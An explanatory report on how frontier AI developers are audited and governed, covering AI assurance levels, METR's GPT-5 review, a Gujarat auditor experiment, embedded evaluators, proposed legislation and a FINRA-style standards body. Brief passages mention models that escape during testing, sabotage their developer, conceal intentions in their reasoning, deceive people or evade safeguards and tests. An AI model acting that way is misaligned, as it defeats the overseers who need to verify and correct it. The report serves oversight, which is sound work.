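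Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. For the developer in the example, that might mean reading records of ordinary work as well as running an escape test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of past use do not reveal new problems before they happen. An auditor probably needs both, because a special test can explore dangers that have not yet appeared, and samples can show whether the model behaves differently outside the test.

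### Four levels of assurance

Audits also differ in how much an outsider can rely on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). In a frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, auditors use secure access to non-public information to rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, runs an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

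| Level | What the auditors do | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine particular AI systems for a limited time | The system and some non-public information, with considerable reliance on what the company tells them |
| AAL-2 | Also examine how the company as a whole manages risk | More internal documents and staff, so that less depends on the company's statements |
| AAL-3 | Probe deeper and for longer, leaving few conclusions to trust | Extensive access to internal systems and records |
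| AAL-4 | Verify continuously, in ways meant to withstand deliberate deception | Lasting access, with technical means of confirming that the evidence is genuine |

The first level roughly matches current best practice. The paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier developers, and the second level as a near-term goal for those with the most advanced models. The fourth is the kind of assurance rival governments would want before relying on an AI treaty, but much of the technology for it does not yet exist.

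In the example, an AAL-1 auditor might test one model and ask the company about escapes. At AAL-2, the auditor would also read the incident reports and interview the people who wrote them. Only auditors at the higher levels would seriously address the possibility that somebody had deleted 20 records.

The signatories have not said which level they will buy. A month's work at AAL-1 and a year's work at AAL-2 would both count as hiring an external auditor, although the board would learn far more from the second.

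Chiodo told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. An engineer can say in five minutes which of those documents matter. Chiodo also argues that the audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, which would make a full audit expensive and limit the number of firms able to do one.

### What METR could not confirm about GPT-5

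METR, the non-profit that compared the frontier safety frameworks, reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* explains how it tested the model on software and research tasks of different lengths. METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about two hours and 17 minutes. It judged this level of ability too low for the model to pose the catastrophic risks it was examining, such as sabotaging its developer or surviving on its own outside the company's control.

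OpenAI gave METR more information than ordinary customers get. It let METR read the model's written reasoning, most of which it hides from users, and answered a list of questions about how it had developed the model. Those answers mattered because the written reasoning would have been poor evidence of what the model was doing if, for example, OpenAI had trained the model in a way that taught it to conceal its intentions.

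METR could not inspect the training process to confirm OpenAI's answers, so its conclusion depended partly on those answers being accurate. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed both limits, and nothing suggests that the answers were false. But readers could not tell whether OpenAI had asked for changes, or what they were.

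The review was close to the first level on Brundage and colleagues' scale. METR mainly tested the model and did not audit how OpenAI ran its test environments, where OpenAI's controls failed a year later.

### Who pays the auditor: an experiment in Gujarat

Companies that choose and pay their own auditors give them a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were hired and paid.

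Many plants in Gujarat had to submit a yearly pollution audit by an outside firm. Each plant picked its auditor and negotiated the fee, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

The researchers took 473 plants and placed 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. The other plants kept the old system. Under the new rules:

- The experiment assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not look for a lenient one.
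- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, so the plant could not reward or punish the result.
- Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements. An auditor who invented ten readings could expect them to re-check about two.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for soot and dust exceeded the legal limit. When the researchers had the same plants measured again, 59% exceeded it. Many of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, as would be expected if they chose numbers that would pass.

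Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk from an accurate report because the regulator could fine or close them. In 2015, Gujarat made random assignment of auditors its policy.

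The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the re-checks, for instance, because an auditor who no longer feared losing a client could still save money by skipping the visit and making up the numbers.

### Could AI companies copy Gujarat?

The six signatories will hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did under the old system. They could instead adopt a version of the new system, in which each company would pay $5 million a year into a common fund and an independent office would use the $30 million to pay auditors it assigned at random. An auditor that wrote a harsh report on OpenAI would lose no income, because OpenAI would have no say in hiring it. The office could set aside part of the fund for a second team to repeat some of the work.

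This would be harder than in Gujarat, which had many auditors who could measure smoke. Few organisations can examine a frontier model, and some of them already work for the companies. If only four firms were qualified and two had helped a company design its controls, only two would be left in the lottery for that company.

Re-checking an AI audit would also be less conclusive than re-checking a chimney's emissions. Two engineers who measure the same chimney on the same day should get similar numbers, and the law sets a limit to compare them with. Two teams testing a model for hacking ability may honestly disagree because they used different tasks or allowed different numbers of attempts. An AI audit scheme could start with simple facts that are easier to re-check, such as whether an alarm went off on a given date and who responded.

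The most serious difference is that the accord sends the auditor's report to a committee of the company's own directors, whereas in Gujarat it went to a regulator with the power to close the plant. None of the accord's four commitments mentions publishing the report. Honest auditors might therefore change less at an AI company than they did at a factory, unless the directors are willing to act against their own executives.

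Large AI companies also have more to lose from a scandal than a small dye works, and a well-known audit firm has a reputation to protect. These pressures may keep AI auditors more honest than Gujarat's were under the old system. Financial auditing involves similar pressures, yet American law still restricts the other services an accounting firm may sell to a listed company it audits.

### Embedded evaluators

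An audit firm that visits once a year sees what the company has prepared for it. Some proposals would instead place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Amodei, in an essay of 12 September 2026 calling for slower AI development, proposed giving such teams "employee-like access" to verify whether companies follow their safety practices and commitments.

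Anthropic would give the evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and the right to publish their findings. It could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. METR did not have this protection when it reviewed GPT-5.

Critics doubt that the evaluators would stay independent. Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, go to staff drinks on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects disputes over redactions to be political and commercial rather than technical. For example, a company might sincerely regard the details of a failed safeguard as security-sensitive, but those details might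 be the whole finding.

American regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and they move senior examiners to other banks after a few years to limit their attachment to any one bank. This is only a partial answer for the accord's outside auditors, because bank examiners work for the government and have its powers.

Musk has suggested that AI companies test each other's models before release, and wants three or four leading Chinese companies to take part. Rivals would have the expertise that other evaluators often lack, and no wish to be lenient. But they would also learn a competitor's secrets and might gain from delaying its product.

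### Two bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would require frontier developers to have embedded evaluators. OpenAI supports it. Amodei's version depends on each company's consent, so a company could end the arrangement after a bad report. Under the bill, having no evaluators would be illegal. The question from Gujarat would remain, because a company could still look for friendly evaluators if it were allowed to choose them. The bill does not appear to have passed, and members would have to reintroduce it if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

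Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

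Without a licensing requirement, new evaluators could start work quickly, which is useful when so few exist. But a company could also present a consultant with little relevant experience as its evaluator, since no official would have vetted the choice.

The proposals differ most in what happens after an evaluator finds a problem. For example, an evaluator might discover that a developer skipped half of its planned tests of whether its model could help with biological weapons and intends to release the model next week. Under the accord, the evaluator would tell the board committee, which is supposed to make sure that the company runs the missing tests. Under Amodei's proposal, the evaluator could also tell the public. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could go to court, but a judge might well allow the release because missing tests would not prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

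A high bar protects companies from officials who want to block a product for political reasons, a real concern after the dispute over Fable 5. A bill could keep that protection and still let the government delay a release until the developer finishes the tests it promised to run.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on this was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite the provision. Depending on the new wording, the bill could displace the Illinois audit requirement.

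### Supporters and critics of the accord

David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the accord showed companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the free-market Cato Institute calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

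Speed is a strong point in the accord's favour. The companies signed it about two months after the attack on Hugging Face, while Congress remained at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier House report's AI proposals obsolete. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they can revise the one-page accord at their next meeting.

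Zuckerberg and Amodei, both signatories, described the accord as only a start. Zuckerberg stressed that auditors would report to company boards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. The article also reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the approach and argues that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm. Liability would work without an auditor, because a company that expected to pay for the damage its models caused would have its own reason to check them. Courts are beginning to consider how far liability extends. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic told potential investors that it might face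 "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes that frontier developers say they are trying to prevent.

Other critics accept audits but want further measures alongside them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. According to Bogen, the missing measures include measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix the faults. The accord partly covers the duty to fix faults, since the board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but it includes neither of the other two.

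Desai concentrates on the auditors. The accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls and ask it to examine only a few of them. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, independent review of the auditors' work, and reports that state clearly what they left out.

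The accounting profession already has rules of this kind, and parts of it are moving into AI. The American accountants' institute, the AICPA, has announced a joint service with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service combines an established examination of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. It suits a business buying a customer service agent better than a developer training a frontier model, but quarterly tests would help both, since a model may change several times between annual audits. A separate 2026 plan would go further and have a new body accredit the auditors of frontier developers.

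## The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a private body that would write safety standards for the most capable AI models and accredit the people who audit their developers. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association with similar aims but little power.

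### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, five days after the first White House commitments. They wanted it to promote safety research, independent evaluations and common best practices, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* lists the conditions for joining: developing and deploying frontier models, showing a strong commitment to safety, and contributing to joint projects. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

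The forum lets rivals compare methods, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. But it cannot inspect members, fine them or make them adopt a practice, and it has no authority over non-members. An essay in Lawfare noted that every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to the forum.

### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a much stronger body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, recalls proposing a body modelled on FINRA in April, and Google published its own version in June.

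Under Hassabis's plan, the body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold for each. Any model above those thresholds would count as frontier, whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. Its developer would submit it for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Developers would help design the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them private so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

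Developers would submit models voluntarily until the tests had proved reliable. After that, a model would have to pass before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger seemed serious enough. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

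Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called the proposal thoughtful, according to Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but asked for independent audits and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. Kahn adds that even compulsory tests would miss a model that a foreign government built for its own military, since that government would not need access to American customers.

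### The federal version stalls

Hassabis's compulsory stage depended on the government, because no private body can keep a product off the American market. In July the White House was considering a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, describes a body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which also supervises FINRA. Gadinis (2026) writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that by September the Treasury wanted the body to report to one of its own officials.

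The administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, but the order did not win enough internal support. Li's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the stall to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

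The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the companies began their discussions before Amodei publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### What the body would do

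On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Nearly everything known about the body's design comes from that article's unnamed sources. They described four tasks:

- **Turning past pledges into standards.** In 2023 companies promised to publish a report on each "significant" new model. A standard could define the word, for example as any model with more than a million users, and require the report by the day of release.
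- **Supporting outside tests before release.** The body could set the minimum time and access that testers get, which neither the White House commitments nor the EU's AI Act specifies.
- **Setting rules for reporting incidents.** California and New York set different deadlines, and the body could hold its members to the shorter one everywhere. Its rule could also cover escapes during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which California's law missed.
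- **Accrediting auditors.** The body would decide what qualifications a person or firm needs to audit a model or its developer.

The examples are only illustrative, because the companies have not published any draft standards. The accreditation work may come too late for the first audits under the White House accord, because the accord's six signatories promised to hire auditors by 31 December.

In September, the companies had still not settled who could join, according to Li. They did not expect Meta and many open-weight developers to be in the first round of assessments, although a developer whose model passed the capability threshold could come under the standards later. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the body's enforcement powers either.

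The working group was also divided over whether the body should test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department unit, already does some of this work, but some members doubted that it had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more. The group had not agreed how to divide the work between the two bodies. If both tested a model for hacking ability and got different results, a developer would need to know which result counted.

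The people under discussion for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet contacted some of these people. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive (金融界, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*, 2026). As of early December, the companies do not appear to have published a charter, launched the body or appointed anyone.

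One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern.

### How FINRA works

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left American stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", as quoted by the Cato Institute. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. It let them form an association, register it with the SEC and write rules for its members. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered in 1939, and in 2007 it merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to become FINRA.

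Membership was voluntary at first, but the 1938 Maloney Act let members deny outsiders the favourable prices they gave one another, so a broker who stayed out lost money. In 1983, Congress made membership compulsory for most firms that trade securities with the public. FINRA now oversees about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 individual brokers, and their fees pay for most of its work.

Suppose FINRA wants firms to keep every text message between a broker and a customer. It files the proposed rule with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. Minor rules can take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

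FINRA then inspects firms at least once every four years, and more often if they seem risky. An examiner can demand the messages, and a broker who refuses to hand them over can lose the right to work in the industry. If the firm has deleted them, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a case before a hearing panel. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, and the firm can appeal.

Expulsion puts a firm out of business because the law forbids it to deal with the public as a non-member. But in 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from using a fast-track procedure to expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body could not wield so much power unsupervised.

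### FINRA's failures

FINRA and its predecessor missed one of the largest frauds of the period, in which Allen Stanford's firm sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that examiners had received credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 but had not followed them up properly. One reason was that they doubted they had authority over certificates from an offshore bank. An AI standards body could make the same mistake if its rules covered only released models and the danger came from a model that a developer used only internally.

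Other critics say FINRA is lenient with the firms that fund it. Kahn cites whistleblowers who accused it of doing little about problem brokers at major firms. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. Fines for AI developers would have to be far larger to deter violations.

FINRA has also been slow to use new powers. It gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but applied it to none in the first year, according to SLCG Economic Consulting. SLCG used public records of complaints and disciplinary cases to identify at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. The consultancy advises firms involved in securities litigation, so it has a stake in the subject, but anyone can check the records.

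These failures show that compulsory membership, inspectors and a government supervisor are not always enough, and the proposed AI body would start without compulsory membership or a government supervisor. They do not show that brokers would behave better without FINRA, or that the SEC would do the job better alone, since the SEC also missed Stanford's fraud for years.

### Powers that need a law

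| Feature | FINRA | The AI body, as reported | Could companies create it by agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Undecided | Only for companies that choose to join |
| Rules | Need SEC approval in most cases | No government approval | Yes, but they would bind only members |
| Inspections | FINRA can demand members' records | Accredited auditors; other powers undecided | Yes, if members sign contracts allowing them |
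| Fines | Yes | Undecided | Yes, within limits set by contract and antitrust law |
| Expulsion | Ends a firm's business with the public | Undecided | Yes, but the company could go on selling AI |
| Appeal | To the SEC, then federal courts | Undecided | Private arbitration, but no appeal to a regulator |
| Legal protection | Broad immunity for regulatory work | None announced | No |

Contracts could achieve more than the reports suggest. Each member might deposit $100 million with a trustee and lose part of it for breaking a rule. The deposit would have to remain at risk for some time after a member resigned, or a company could resign just before an inspection. Even then, a company that stood to gain $500 million from releasing a model without the required tests might accept the loss.

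Nuclear utilities made a private inspection body work even though it had no legal powers of its own, but they needed insurance, and the federal regulator could close their plants. An AI developer expelled from the proposed Standards Authority could keep selling its model unless customers, insurers or governments required membership.

An executive order could not close this gap. The laws behind FINRA cover securities, and Congress passed separate statutes for the private regulators of futures trading and horseracing. A supervised AI body would therefore probably need its own statute before it could bind companies that refused to join. It would also face the constitutional limits at issue in FINRA's Alpine case. A paper from the free-market Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) objects to an AI version of FINRA on constitutional grounds. A purely private body largely avoids that objection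 because it exercises no government power.

The best argument for self-regulation here is speed. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking, although a year earlier the paper had published an argument for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies.

### Would it shut out rivals?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few companies deciding who writes them. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for the tactic of supporting a rule that is expensive for everyone because it hurts smaller competitors more.

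If meeting the body's standards cost $30 million a year in staff, tests and audits, a developer earning $30 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while one earning $300 million would spend 10%. The larger developer might welcome the standards for this advantage, even if they did nothing for safety.

Developers of open-weight models might also be unable to meet some standards, however carefully they test their models before release. For example, a standard might require a company to cut off dangerous users within an hour and to repair serious flaws after release. A developer can do this if the model runs only on its own computers, but not once people have downloaded it.

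Hassabis answers that startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt and that open-source representatives would sit on the board. The body could also charge fees in proportion to revenue. Some rules that burden open-weight developers have a sound basis, since nobody can recall a downloaded model and users can remove its safeguards. A fair standard would limit the outcome, such as how much help a novice may get with a biological weapon, and let each developer show that its model stays within that limit even after tampering.

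None of this is yet part of a published plan. Leaving Meta and open-weight developers out of the first assessments would spare them the cost, but it could also exclude them while the three founders write rules that later apply to everyone. Gomez's objection would be much weaker if outsiders had votes before the body set its first benchmarks.

### Antitrust limits on joint standards

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements to fix prices or divide customers are illegal almost automatically. Courts usually judge joint standards more leniently, weighing their benefits against any harm to competition, because common standards can make products safer and help buyers compare them.

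The procedure for adopting a standard matters as well as its content. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire safety association and vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the company behind the campaign was not immune from antitrust liability. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would take a similar risk if they recruited voters to exclude open-weight models.

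A 2004 law gives standards bodies some antitrust protection. Courts must weigh the benefits of their standards work before ruling it illegal, and a body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission in time can limit its liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. But the body must meet the federal test for consensus standards, which requires openness and a balance of interests, so three incumbents voting alone would fail. The protection does not cover the companies that take part.

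Agreeing on how to test a model is therefore much safer than agreeing on when to release one. Three developers that adopt the same test for hacking ability still compete if each decides what to do with the result, but if they agree that none will release a new model before March, they restrict what customers can buy. Hassabis's suggestion that the body might coordinate a slowdown is the riskiest part of the proposal in this respect, though it could matter a great deal in an emergency.

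On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The subscribers will need evidence of an agreement, because competitors may independently reach the same opinion and say so. Three of the companies had a chance to agree on a slowdown during the talks about a standards body, but the talks do not show that they did.

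Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The companies can also ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge their plan, but its answer would not stop customers from suing. FINRA has more protection because courts have blocked some antitrust claims over conduct the SEC supervises.

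### How a regulator could recognise its standards

Accounting offers a precedent for a private standards body that won recognition by changing how it was run. Professional bodies set up an international accounting committee in 1973, and for about 25 years it was, in Gadinis's words, "a club". The SEC would not recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 a board replaced it, with members who worked full-time, gave up their ties to their firms and drew salaries from a separate foundation. A group of public authorities later gained a veto over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

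The United States kept its own private board, and a 2002 law sets conditions for the SEC to recognise such a body's accounting standards. For example, most of the trustees must have had no connection with an accounting firm for two years, and listed companies must pay a fee, so that none can threaten to withdraw its money. Gadinis favours a similar design for AI because, after a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, the president can dismiss the heads of almost every federal agency. But accounting standards matter to American companies mainly because the SEC enforces them, so an AI board would still need a public authority to enforce its standards.

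For recognition in the United States, the AI body and its supporters would probably have to take these steps:

1. Transfer the power to write standards from the three companies to a board with no financial ties to them.
2. Publish drafts, answer comments and give votes to customers, critics and rival developers. This would let federal agencies treat the results as consensus standards.
3. Write requirements that a company can fail, with a test method and a limit wherever the science allows.
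4. Have independent auditors check compliance and publish the results. *Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards*, an open letter from campaign groups about climate standards, also calls for limits on selling other services to the companies under audit.
5. Persuade a legislature or agency to name the standards in a law, rule or contract.

States already offer some ways to take the last step. A Texas company could argue that the standards are a "recognised framework" under the state's legal defence, and New York's new AI office has broad power to write rules. ARI (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that federal regulators hold every large developer's safety framework to minimum standards, and those standards could draw on the body's work. A law making membership compulsory, like the one Congress passed for brokers in 1983, would go furthest.

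The EU has a stricter procedure. Only its three recognised standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) can write a harmonised standard, so the American body could not earn a presumption of conformity for its own text. The Commission would first have to request a standard for general-purpose models. The companies could then offer their text to the European committees, whose national delegations would revise and approve it. The Commission would check that the result covered the duties in the AI Act before citing it in the Official Journal.

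A developer could use the body's standards in Europe sooner by presenting them to the AI Office as its own method of compliance or as evidence of the state of the art, though the Office could decide that they were not strict enough. Britain may offer a less formal route. Its AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is working with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but that it does not intend to impose requirements.
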